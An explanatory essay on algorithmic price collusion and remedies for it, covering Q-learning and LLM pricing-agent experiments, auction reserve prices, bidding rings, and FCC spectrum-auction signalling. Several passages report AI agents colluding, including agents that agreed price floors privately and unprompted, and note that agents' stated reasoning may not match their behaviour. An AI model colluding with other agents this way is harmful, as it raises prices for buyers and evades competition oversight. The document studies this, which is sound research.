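# Stopping collusion among AI agents: changing the agents or changing the market rules

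## How collusion is sustained, and the two places to intervene

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level although nobody designed it to. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Firms can now hand the whole pricing decision to an AI agent, a program that receives a goal in plain language and works out how to pursue it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Delta has announced that generative AI determines a portion of its domestic fares. Agents can also bid in auctions, where collusion instead keeps bids low and the seller earns less.

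Anyone who wants to prevent collusion can change either the agents or the market rules. An agent-side fix changes an AI agent's instructions, training, or learning rule, or the numbers inside the model while it runs. A market-rule fix changes the rules that all participants face, such as which prices they can see, how a platform ranks them, or what fine they risk. Judging either kind of fix requires some idea of what keeps prices high.

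### Why a high price needs a threat

The competitive price, which game theorists call the Nash equilibrium of the one-period game, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single period. It is usually somewhat above cost, because products differ a little and each seller has some customers who prefer its version. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, so it is the price a single owner of all the firms would choose.

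Rivals collude when they keep prices away from the competitive level to their joint gain. Collusion is explicit when they agree to do this, and tacit when they neither communicate nor agree but each recognises that its profit depends on how the others react. Riemer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* that the major economies punish explicit collusion and mostly permit tacit collusion, though the harm can be just as great. Part of the justification is an assumption that independent firms can hardly collude without communicating. If software can do so, that assumption fails, and there may be no email or meeting for a prosecutor to find.

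Neither kind is easy to sustain. When two sellers both charge the monopoly price, each could cut its own price a little and take customers from the other. The high price lasts only if each seller expects its rival's response to cost it more later than the cut brings in now. For this reason, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, look for a scheme of reward and punishment. They do not treat high prices alone as proof of collusion, because sellers may also charge too much when they have failed to find the price that suits them best.

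One can write the seller's comparison down exactly. Let $\pi^C$ be its profit per period while both sellers keep the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the one period in which it undercuts (or "deviates"), and $\pi^N$ its profit once both have fallen back to the competitive price. Let $\delta$ be its patience, also known as the discount factor: the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. The simplest threat is the "grim trigger", under which any price cut sends both sellers to the competitive price for good. Keeping the high price is then worth

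$$\pi^C + \delta \pi^C + \delta^2 \pi^C + \dots = \frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta},$$

while undercutting is worth $\pi^D$ now and $\delta \pi^N/(1-\delta)$ afterwards. Rearranging, undercutting does not pay as long as

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

The numerator is the temptation, the extra profit from undercutting for one period. The denominator is the temptation plus the profit the seller forgoes in each later period. Both sellers must meet the condition, because one impatient seller is enough to bring the price down.

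### The condition in numbers

Much of the experimental work uses one small simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues brought into this literature and which *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes as the standard benchmark. Two sellers offer similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit and a quality of 2. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, according to a "logit" formula:

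$$q_i = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the quantity that seller $i$ sells at price $p_i$, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. If it were smaller, buyers would switch sellers over a smaller price gap. The 100 sets the scale and can be read as a hundred potential customers. Profit is the quantity times the margin over cost.

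| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Best undercut of a rival at the monopoly price | 1.662 | 1.925 | 41.17 | 20.09 |

About 94 of the hundred customers buy at the competitive price, but only 73 buy at the monopoly price, and each of those 73 pays 0.45 more.

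The temptation is 41.17 − 33.75 = 7.42, and the loss in each later period is 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46. The patience threshold is therefore 7.42 / 18.88, or about 0.39, which agrees with the figure of about 40 percent from Calvano and colleagues for the same market. This threshold is low compared with the 0.95 used in their experiments, or with the per-period patience of about 0.999999 for a real firm that discounts profit at 5 percent a year and changes its price every ten minutes. The punishment also doesn't have to be permanent. If the rival answers a cut with one period at the competitive price and then returns to the collusive price, undercutting still earns less than colluding for any seller with patience above about 0.65.

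Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because a seller who undercuts takes customers from more rivals at once. For three identical sellers, Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, put the competitive price at about 1.37 and the monopoly price at about 2.00, which implies a threshold of about 0.49.

The same numbers supply the usual score for collusion. Profit gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

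where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. It is 0 at 22.29, 1 at 33.75, and about a half when each seller earns 28. The score tracks what sellers get, which is not always a guide to what buyers suffer. If prices overshoot the monopoly level, profits fall again while buyers go on paying more.

### Algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software would find such a scheme by itself. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action. Their version stored one estimate for every combination of last period's two prices and the price it might charge next, which makes 3,375 entries with fifteen possible prices. After each period, the program moved one entry part of the way towards the sum of the profit just earned and $\delta$ times the highest estimate for the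 new pair of prices. The value of $\delta$ therefore set how patient the program was. At first the programs picked prices at random, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

Across a wide range of settings, pairs of these programs ended with profit gains between 70 and 90 percent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut left the program that made it worse off. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish a price cut, prices were close to competitive. When they lowered patience to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that could come from the coarse grid of allowed prices alone.

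This is good evidence that a threat held the prices up, but it is more doubtful that real markets work this way. A typical pair needed about 850,000 periods to settle, longer than any retailer would wait. Bichler and colleagues add that other researchers found no collusion when Q-learning programs explored enough, or saw it collapse when programs trained in one market moved to another. They also note that there is little sign that firms price with Q-learning. However, they report field evidence that does not depend on any particular algorithm. In German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both had adopted pricing software, while local monopolists' margins did not change.

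### Language models in the same market

Large language models removed the obstacle of slow training. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it first to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and then to give responses that people find satisfactory. To use one as a pricing agent, a developer sends it the goal, the cost and the sales record each period and takes the price from its answer. The model has already learned from whatever its training text contained about business, including textbook accounts of oligopoly. As it turns input into output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these and alter them while the model runs, for instance by adding a fixed set of numbers (a "steering vector") that pushes behaviour one way.

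*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) reports the experiment that prompted most of the later work. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the logit market for 300 periods. Each agent received its own sales and profit and both sellers' prices for the last hundred periods, plus notes it had written to itself the period before, but not the demand formula. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither had any information that its competitor was a machine. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention rivals' reactions, price wars or cooperation.

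Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions, 21 times each, and measured prices over the last fifty periods. The first version added a reminder not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a statement that pricing below the competitor will typically lead to more sales. Both produced prices above the competitive level. Prices were clearly higher under the first version, in some runs above even the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Under the second, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit 28.6, a profit gain of about 0.55.

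The second group seems to have priced lower because the wording of its instructions shifted what the agents attended to, not because it had learned something about demand. When fresh agents with the first set of instructions were asked whether undercutting sells more, they answered yes in all twenty trials. This is a problem for any rule about what firms may write in a prompt, because nothing in either version looks like an invitation to collude.

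Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for an explanation. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences were about price wars, but nearly all of those urged avoiding one, and they came more often from the agents with the first instructions. Because an agent's written reasons may not be its real ones, the researchers tested whether such sentences affected prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, erased its other notes, and let it set a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting, implanted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. The other notes were erased in both tests, so the erasing cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions. The agents did act on these thoughts, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive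 and the monopoly price, so worry about price wars looks like one cause among several.

The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker than it was for Q-learning. When one agent's price moved by 0.10, the other's next price moved in the same direction by an average of about 0.01 under the first instructions and about 0.002 under the second. These averages cover ordinary small movements, and a large, deliberate cut might well provoke a stronger response. But a response as mild as these would hardly deter a seller who had worked out the 7.42 available from undercutting. Language models may hold back from undercutting largely because they have read about price wars and expect one, and they may seldom test whether one would follow.

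Newer models still show the tendency. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, a profit gain of 0.43. (Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have been uneven between sellers, runs or periods.) Fish and colleagues also found that bidding agents shaded their bids in a first-price auction, again depending on the wording. Lee and Park tested nine language models in the logit market, and all three proprietary models kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three sellers.

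In August 2026, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, from the AI company Anthropic, described a looser test, in which three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs played pricing games, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. One had remarked at the start that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". This was explicit collusion, and nobody had asked for it. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This second result is harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under full competition, but it does show that a public price list is enough for agents to line up their prices.

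### Changing the terms, or changing who weighs them

The patience condition gives a way to sort the remedies. A market-rule fix changes the profits in the fraction, or the chance that punishment follows. Suppose a platform sends extra customers to whoever is cheapest, so that the best undercut earns a fifth more. In the two-seller market the threshold goes from 0.39 to 0.58. Suppose instead that colluding sellers face a fine with an expected cost of 5 per period. Then it goes to 0.66. Hiding prices works through detection. Keppo and colleagues extend the condition to a rival that notices a cut only with probability $\rho$:

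$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}.$$

With the logit numbers and a one-in-two chance of detection, the threshold is 0.56.

None of these would deter a seller with patience of 0.95. To make the monopoly price unsustainable for such a seller, the expected fine would have to take about 10.5 of the 11.46 that collusion brings in, or the chance of detection would have to fall to around 3 percent. The condition only covers whether a price could last among sellers who calculate perfectly, not what a learning program will find, so these figures are less discouraging for market rules than they first appear. In the Q-learning experiments, the profit gain began to fall well before patience came near the threshold. A rule that only makes collusion less rewarding or harder for programs to discover may therefore do more good than the calculation implies.

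An agent-side fix leaves the profits unchanged and changes how the agent weighs them. With Q-learning, that could be as simple as setting $\delta$ to a low number. A language model has no such setting and has to be instructed in words, and instructions about patience have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues gave agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 an explicit discount factor. Two agents with 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, and two with 0 settled at the competitive price of 1.47. Fish and colleagues told their agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and the average price stayed at 1.69. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because an agent can prefer earlier profit with any discount factor below 1, including everything between 0.39 and 1, whereas a discount factor of 0 gives future profit no weight at all. As a side effect,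 agents told to discount the future mentioned price wars in their plans 1.7 times as often as before.

Even stating patience as an explicit number did not give precise control over prices. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the patient pair charged 2.31 and the impatient pair 1.05, barely above cost. At 2.31 each seller earns about 23.9, hardly more than under competition, while buyers pay far more than a profit-maximizing cartel would charge. Agents like these charge more when they are patient, as the condition implies, but they do not work out their prices from it.

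Supervising an agent through its written reasoning may not prevent collusion either. In Lee and Park's three-seller markets, GPT-5 was the model whose stated reasoning best matched the actual pattern of influence among the sellers' prices, yet it still priced above the competitive level. This is why there is interest in working directly on an agent's activations rather than its text. If the suspicion about expected price wars is right, this approach could change the expectation itself, whereas a new market rule works only once the agents find out that undercutting is now profitable.

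Firms have a financial reason not to install any agent-side fix. In the two-seller market, a firm whose agent always charges the competitive price earns 22.29 per period once its rival has responded, compared with 33.75 if both had kept prices high. The firm's owner loses about a third of the profit, and the customers who benefit have no say in which agent the firm runs.

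## A reserve price against a bidding ring

A seller who suspects bidders of colluding usually can't choose who bids or what software they use, but can set the terms of the auction, including the reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. Economists worked out how to set a reserve price against colluding bidders decades before AI agents began bidding. The reserve price they recommend depends on what the bidders are willing to pay and how many of them collude, not on whether they are people or programs.

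### How a ring works

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with one another. The classic theory concerns two auction formats. In an ascending (or English) auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Since a bidder's own bid in a second-price auction affects whether it wins but not what it pays, it does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. Without collusion, both formats sell the item to whoever values it most, at a price close to the runner-up's value.

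Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 6. If they compete, the first wins and pays 8. If the first two form a ring and the second does not bid, the price falls to 6 and the ring saves 2. A ring of the first and third bidders would save nothing, because the second would still push the price to 8. A ring gains only if it includes the two bidders with the highest values.

The ring therefore has to find out which member values the item most, and members may have reasons to lie. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) models a solution in which the ring holds a private auction of its own, called a knockout. A banker from outside the auction first pays every member a fixed sum. Each member then privately reports a value to the banker. The banker sends the member with the highest report to the auction, advising it to bid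 that amount, and tells the others to stay out. If the chosen member wins, it pays the seller the auction price and pays the banker the difference between that price and the second-highest report in the ring. In the example, it pays 6 to the seller and 2 to the banker.

The winner pays 8 in total, the same as under competition, and cannot reduce this by misreporting its value. Every member also keeps the fixed sum, so each does better by joining than by staying outside. The banker breaks even on average if the fixed sums add up to the ring's expected saving.

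Graham and Marshall based their description of rings on interviews with ring members and with auctioneers who fought them. One retired auctioneer said that in forty years he had never attended an auction without a ring. Many rings held the knockout after the main auction rather than before it, and their members made sham bids against each other to hide the arrangement. Auctioneers responded by raising reserves and inventing bids.

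All of this relies on members paying each other. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, call a ring that can do this a strong cartel and one that cannot a weak cartel. A strong cartel in effect auctions the item again among its members. A weak cartel's best strategy is for its members to submit identical bids, so the winner is chosen at random and is often not the member who values the item most. Side payments also matter to human bidders in the laboratory. In *Collusion through communication in auctions*, pairs of bidders could talk before a single sealed-bid auction. When they could also pay each other, more than 70 percent of auctions ended near the lowest possible price.

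Pricing agents that observe only each other's prices are closer to the weak cartel. The seller still receives the same amount from a weak cartel as from a strong one that includes all the bidders, provided every member willing to pay the reserve bids exactly the reserve. The members bear the loss from choosing the winner at random.

### Which format tempts members to cheat

A ring also needs its members to keep to their agreement. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed that this is easier in some auction formats than in others. For example, if two colluding bidders have values of 10 and 8 in a second-price auction with a reserve of 4, the ring can have the first bidder bid 10 and pay 4. The second bidder could then win only by bidding more than 10, and would pay 10 for something worth 8 to it, so it has no incentive to break the agreement.

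In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the chosen bidder must bid 4 to pay 4. The other can then bid 4.01, take the item and make a profit of nearly 4. The ring could pay it about that much to stay out, but in a bigger ring every member with a similar opportunity would want a payment too. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, reached a similar conclusion for rings that include only some of the bidders. If such a ring can't control its members' bids, it can end all rivalry among them at a second-price auction, but not at a first-price one. Graham and Marshall had evidence of rings at first-price auctions in the United States, but these always included every bidder and seemed rather unstable.

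The evidence that changing the auction format deters collusion is mixed. When Hinloopen and Onderstal compared the two formats in a laboratory, ring members defected about equally often in both, although the rings that held together paid less in ascending auctions. Robinson's argument also concerns only a single auction. If the same bidders meet repeatedly, the threat of future punishment can hold a first-price ring together, and if bidders learn by trial and error, the ranking of the formats by vulnerability to collusion can reverse. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, show that smaller details also matter. The way an ascending or second-price auction registers bidders and reveals information can completely prevent some types of collusion, or accidentally help them.

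### The best reserve

Whatever the format, a ring that includes every bidder faces no competing bid, so it pays the reserve and nothing more. Suppose there are $n$ bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The ring buys if at least one member's value reaches the reserve $r$. All $n$ values fall below $r$ with probability $r^n$, so the seller's expected revenue is

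$$R(r) = r\,(1-r^n).$$

A higher reserve brings in more when the item sells, but makes a sale less likely. Setting the derivative, $1-(n+1)r^n$, to zero gives the best balance:

$$r^* = \left(\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

At this reserve, the item goes unsold with probability $1/(n+1)$.

When two bidders form a ring, the seller's best reserve is 0.577, which yields revenue of 0.385 and leaves the item unsold a third of the time. If the two competed, the best reserve would be 0.5 and revenue would be 0.417. Against a ring of five, the best reserve is 0.699, which yields revenue of 0.582 and leaves the item unsold a sixth of the time. If the five competed, revenue would be 0.672. A seller who kept the reserve at 0.5 against the ring of five would get only 0.484, so raising it to 0.699 recovers a little over half of the revenue otherwise lost to the ring.

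With five competing bidders, the best reserve raises revenue only from 0.667 to 0.672, so a seller used to competition may have given the reserve little thought. But if all five bidders join the ring, a seller without a reserve earns nothing.

Graham and Marshall also covered rings that leave some bidders out, and proved that the best reserve rises with the size of the ring. For a ring of $k$ out of $n$ bidders with uniform values, their condition simplifies to

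$$1+(n-k)\,r^{k-1} = (2n-k+1)\,r^k.$$

With five bidders in the auction, it gives these results:

| Bidders in the ring | Best reserve | Revenue at the best reserve | Revenue if the reserve stays at 0.5 | Chance of no sale at the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.662 | 0.661 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.641 | 0.633 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.613 | 0.580 | 12% |
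| 5 | 0.699 | 0.582 | 0.484 | 17% |

Most of the seller's loss comes when the last outsiders join the ring. A ring of two or three costs the seller little, and adjusting the reserve to it gains almost nothing. With the reserve at 0.5, one bidder who stays outside a ring of four raises revenue to 0.580, nearly what the seller gets from the best possible reserve against a ring of all five. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) proposes an auction that relies on a detector of colluders. It likewise finds that only large colluding groups seriously harm the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price rule to the sale of several items.

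A high reserve does not stop rings from forming, even when it leaves their members worse off than competition would. With uniform values and fewer than five bidders, Graham and Marshall found that members of a full ring do worse at the seller's best reserve against the ring than they would by competing at the lower reserve the seller would otherwise set. For two bidders, the expected joint gain is 0.153 in the ring and 0.167 under competition. But at any given reserve, each member gains from a larger ring, so all the bidders join and the seller sets a high reserve. Both the seller and the bidders would prefer competition, but neither side can bring it about alone.

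### What the seller has to know

The calculation assumes that the seller knows the distribution of values and the size of the ring. Sellers would naturally estimate values from past bids, but a ring that has been holding bids down will have distorted those estimates. Errors about the ring are easier to tolerate. Raising the reserve from 0.5 to 0.699 lowers revenue by 0.033 if the five bidders are competing and raises it by 0.098 if they are all in a ring. The higher of these two reserves is therefore better when the chance of a full ring is above about one in four.

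The seller also has to be able to refuse a sale, and the bidders have to believe it. If a ring expects an unsold painting to return next month at a lower reserve, it can wait. An advertising slot or a seat on tonight's flight can't be offered again, so every failed sale is a complete loss. Kumar, Marshall and colleagues (2012) study procurement, where a buyer who dislikes the bids can cancel, find more suppliers and invite new bids. They point to recent cases in which cartels devoted considerable attention to avoiding this.

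In ordinary retail markets, such as the logit market in which the agents set prices, there is often nobody who can set a price limit for all buyers, as an auction's seller can set a reserve price for all bidders. Each shopper can decline to buy from either firm, but only on their own behalf.

### The stamp dealers

Real bidding rings can differ greatly from the model, as the records of a ring of eleven wholesale stamp dealers show. The ring operated mainly in New York auction houses for fifteen to twenty years, until a dealer outside it alerted the authorities in 1997. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) analysed a year of the ring's bids and side payments, covering 1,781 lots.

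Members faxed their knockout bids to a taxi driver the ring employed as its agent. The agent announced the winner of each knockout to the members and usually bid for that winner at the auction, up to the winning knockout bid. Members whose knockout bids were higher than the final auction price shared part of the saving. On one lot, four members bid \$9,000, \$8,000, \$7,500 and \$5,100 in the knockout, and the ring bought it for \$6,750. The first member kept the stamps and paid \$437.50 to the second, \$187.50 to the third and nothing to the fourth.

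These payments grew with a member's own knockout bid, so members bid more than the stamps were worth to them. Asker estimates that a typical stronger member who valued a lot at \$800 bid about \$877. Because the winning knockout bid was also the ring's bidding limit at the auction, the ring sometimes paid more than any member thought a lot was worth. At other times, it lost the lot but drove up the price an outsider paid.

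To measure the harm, Asker estimated how much each bidder actually valued the stamps, using the lots that interested exactly two ring members. On the lots that the ring won, sellers lost an average of \$27 to \$37, or about 3 to 4 percent of the price. Taking the knockout bids at face value would have at least doubled the estimated loss. In 27 percent of these lots, the seller received less than under competition, by an average of 17 percent. In most of the rest, the ring made no difference to the price. Outside bidders probably lost at least as much as sellers, by overpaying or by missing stamps they would otherwise have won. This estimate is rough because the records include only the winning bid at each auction and not the number of outsiders who took part.

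The members did not share the gains according to how much they wanted the stamps. In the two-member knockouts, those whom Asker classed as weaker bidders took most of the benefit, and one of them testified that he mainly aimed to make money from the others. The ring may have let such members stay so that they would keep quiet about it.

A more complete ring can cost the seller much more than 3 or 4 percent. Asker also recounts the 1919 sale of an English country-house library, at which 81 booksellers colluded. They paid £3,161 at the auction, then bid a further £10,292 for the same books in rounds of private knockouts. Those knockouts also encouraged overbidding, so the second figure exaggerates the seller's loss, but overbidding is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The stamp ring faced serious outside bidders, who won 42 percent of the lots it bid on.

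The stamp sellers had reserve prices. All the catalogues mentioned secret reserves, and Christie's did not let a reserve exceed the low end of the published estimate. Asker found no sign that a reserve ever affected a sale. We can therefore learn little from this ring about how well a reserve set to counter a ring would have worked, only that auction houses can go for years without using one that way. One house learned of a ring and told the ring's members that it knew, and the ring stopped operating there.

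### A floor under the price war

In procurement, a buyer invites bids for a job and the lowest bid wins, so the counterpart of a reserve price is a maximum price. The advice from Graham and Marshall and from McAfee and McMillan is to lower that maximum when the bidders collude. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) examines a rule that seems to help the bidders instead, under which the buyer discards any bid below a minimum price.

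Their reasoning starts from the threat of a price war, which holds a cartel together when its members cannot sign contracts. Suppose two builders can each do a job for 80, the maximum price is 100, and they take turns winning at 100. Each earns 10 per job on average. A builder that undercuts slightly out of turn earns nearly 20 once, then nothing if a price war drives bids down to cost. By the patience condition for the grim trigger, collusion holds if patience is at least (20 − 10) / (20 − 0), or 0.5. If the buyer sets a minimum price of 88, each builder still earns 4 per job on average in a price war. The threat therefore deters undercutting less, and the threshold rises to (20 − 10) / (20 − 4), or about 0.63.

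If these builders had been competing all along, however, the buyer would now pay 88 instead of 80. Chassang and Ortner therefore recommend setting the minimum at the bottom of the range of winning bids observed so far. In their model, this changes nothing if the firms compete, and can only lower prices if they collude. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the firms are colluding or what their costs are, which makes this approach much more practical than the reserve-price formula.

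The rule also provides a test for collusion. If firms are competing, a low minimum price should never reduce the winning bids above it. Chassang and Ortner looked for such a reduction in 10,533 public-works auctions in fourteen Japanese cities between 2007 and 2016. Six of the cities introduced minimum prices in that period, officially to prevent bids so low that quality would suffer. The researchers compared these six with similar cities that did not change their rules at the same time.

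They expressed each winning bid as a share of the maximum price and looked at bids above 80 percent, roughly where the minimum lay in Tsuchiura, the city with the best data. After the change, these bids fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points in Tsuchiura and 2.1 points across all the cities. Frequent winners, the most likely cartel members, accounted for most of the drop, while the change for occasional winners was too small to distinguish from chance. A general increase in competition does not easily explain this difference, because it should have lowered both groups' bids.

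The evidence that minimum prices saved the cities money overall is weaker than the evidence that they weakened collusion. When the researchers included the bids below 80 percent, the average fall was 1.5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a rough calibration of their model to Tsuchiura, the effect on the average winning bid ranged from an 11 percent fall to an 11 percent rise, depending largely on how high the city set the minimum.

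The prediction does not require side payments between the firms, so it is relevant to agents that can only react to each other's prices. A minimum price also limits the losses from a price war, a worry that appeared in language models' plans. But the Japanese bidders were firms that knew the rule and had money at stake. A language model that avoids undercutting out of habit might keep doing so no matter how mild the punishment for undercutting became.

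## Withholding information: the American spectrum auctions and RealPage

A minimum price makes a cartel's punishment milder. A regulator can also limit what rivals see of each other's prices or bids, which makes it harder for the cartel to tell when to punish a member.

### Cheating has to be noticed

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler argued that a cartel's main problem is secret price cutting. A member that can't see its rivals' prices has to infer cheating from its own sales, and losing a few customers may just be bad luck. Stigler pointed out that governments often solve this problem for the cartel. When officials open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's name and price, everyone learns at once who broke the agreement.

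*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models how a cartel can operate when its members see only the market price, which falls when a firm produces too much but also when demand is weak. The firms treat any price below a set level as cheating, compete for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to colluding. No firm in the model cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars, because cheating would be profitable if the firms ignored low prices.

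The same reasoning applies to the two-seller logit market. Suppose that while both sellers keep the monopoly price, there is a chance $q$ in each period of a false alarm, which starts a price war of $T$ periods. With patience $\delta$, the sellers then keep this share of what undisturbed collusion would earn them above the competitive profit:

$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-q)-q\,\delta^{T+1}}.$$

With patience of 0.95, a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and price wars lasting five periods, the share is 0.70. The threat of a price war still deters undercutting if a price cut raises the chance of an alarm from 10 percent to at least 32 percent. Poor information therefore reduces a cartel's profits, but it makes collusion impossible only if it is very poor.

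### Messages in the last three digits

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. In its early auctions, it sold hundreds of licences at once, each covering one area, over multiple rounds of bidding. After every round, it published all the bids with the bidders' names. The auction ended when a round passed without a new bid on any licence.

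Selling many licences at once lets bidders collude by dividing them up, without side payments. Suppose two firms each value each of two licences at 10. If both firms bid for both licences, the prices rise to 10 and neither firm gains. If each settles for one licence at a price near zero, each gains almost 10. The firms only have to agree on who takes which licence, but the FCC's rules prohibited bidders from discussing this.

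Some bidders used their bids to send messages. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) studies an auction of 1,479 mobile-phone licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Each market had a number of up to three digits, and bids often ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a bidder could name a market in the last three digits of a bid at almost no cost. USWest and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest also bid \$313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, which McLeod had held since round 24 at \$287,000. McLeod had to pay \$58,000 more to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid \$62,378 on another of McLeod's licences. McLeod then gave up Rochester.

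Bidders could convey the same threat without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were bidding against each other for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave retook Harrisburg at a higher price and stopped bidding on Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for this pattern and found 37 clear episodes. Bidders used codes in 23 of them and won the licence they wanted in 12 of those. They retaliated without codes in the other 14 and won in 7. In this small sample, the codes added little to the success of a threat.

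It is hard to say how much the signalling cost the public. Licences won after a successful signal sold for only \$12 million to \$17.5 million less than the characteristics of those markets predicted, in an auction that raised over \$2 billion. But this figure may understate the cost, because bidders signal where competition is already pushing prices up, and a threat that works well seldom has to be carried out. Cramton and Schwartz therefore also compared the six bidders that signalled regularly with the other 147. The six won about 40 percent of the spectrum. After adjustment for differences between markets, they paid about \$3.06 per person covered on the licences open to firms of any size, while the others paid \$4.41. This gap is large, though it may partly reflect that the six were better at finding bargains. On the licences reserved for small firms, where competition was stronger,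 the two groups paid almost the same before any adjustment.

A general point from Marshall and Marx, who studied which auction details help a ring, applies to the last digits of bids. These digits have no strategic value if bidders compete, so a designer who assumes competition has no reason to restrict them. Bidder registration is a similar detail. When bidders can register under several names and the auctioneer doesn't reveal who placed each bid, a ring can't tell whether a bid against it came from a disloyal member or an outsider.

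### Hiding who is bidding

The FCC first made bidders pick each amount from a short menu instead of typing it in, starting with its sixteenth auction. This made it impossible to put codes in the digits, but bidders could still retaliate against each other. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes an example from 2006. Cavalier Wireless bid on Hawaii, where T-Mobile had been the highest bidder for some sixty rounds. In the next round, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier held. It was T-Mobile's only bid on Columbia in the whole auction. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

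Before that auction, the FCC had voted to hide bidders' identities unless it expected strong competition. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, reported that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission supported hiding them and many mobile carriers opposed it. The FCC measured competition by dividing the total amount of spectrum that bidders had paid deposits to bid for by the amount on sale. For a later auction, it set the cutoff at a ratio of three because it considered retaliation and similar tactics unlikely to succeed at or above that level (Federal Register, 2007). In 2006 the ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

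The FCC dropped this test for its next large sale, which ran from 24 January to 18 March 2008. Its notice, *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007), required anonymous bidding regardless of the level of competition. After each round, bidders saw the highest bid on each licence but not who had made it. The FCC also waited until bidding closed to disclose which licences each firm had applied for and how large a deposit it had paid. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) calls these rules the FCC's standard procedure in its guide to a sale scheduled for June 2026 (FCC, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses*, 2025).

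Bajari and Yeo looked for retaliation in the 2006 and 2008 auctions. The number of episodes fell from 38 to 17 by their strictest definition, but only from 317 to 275 by their loosest. Because the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, episodes per bid fell much more steeply, by about 80 percent on the strict definition and 60 percent on the loose one.

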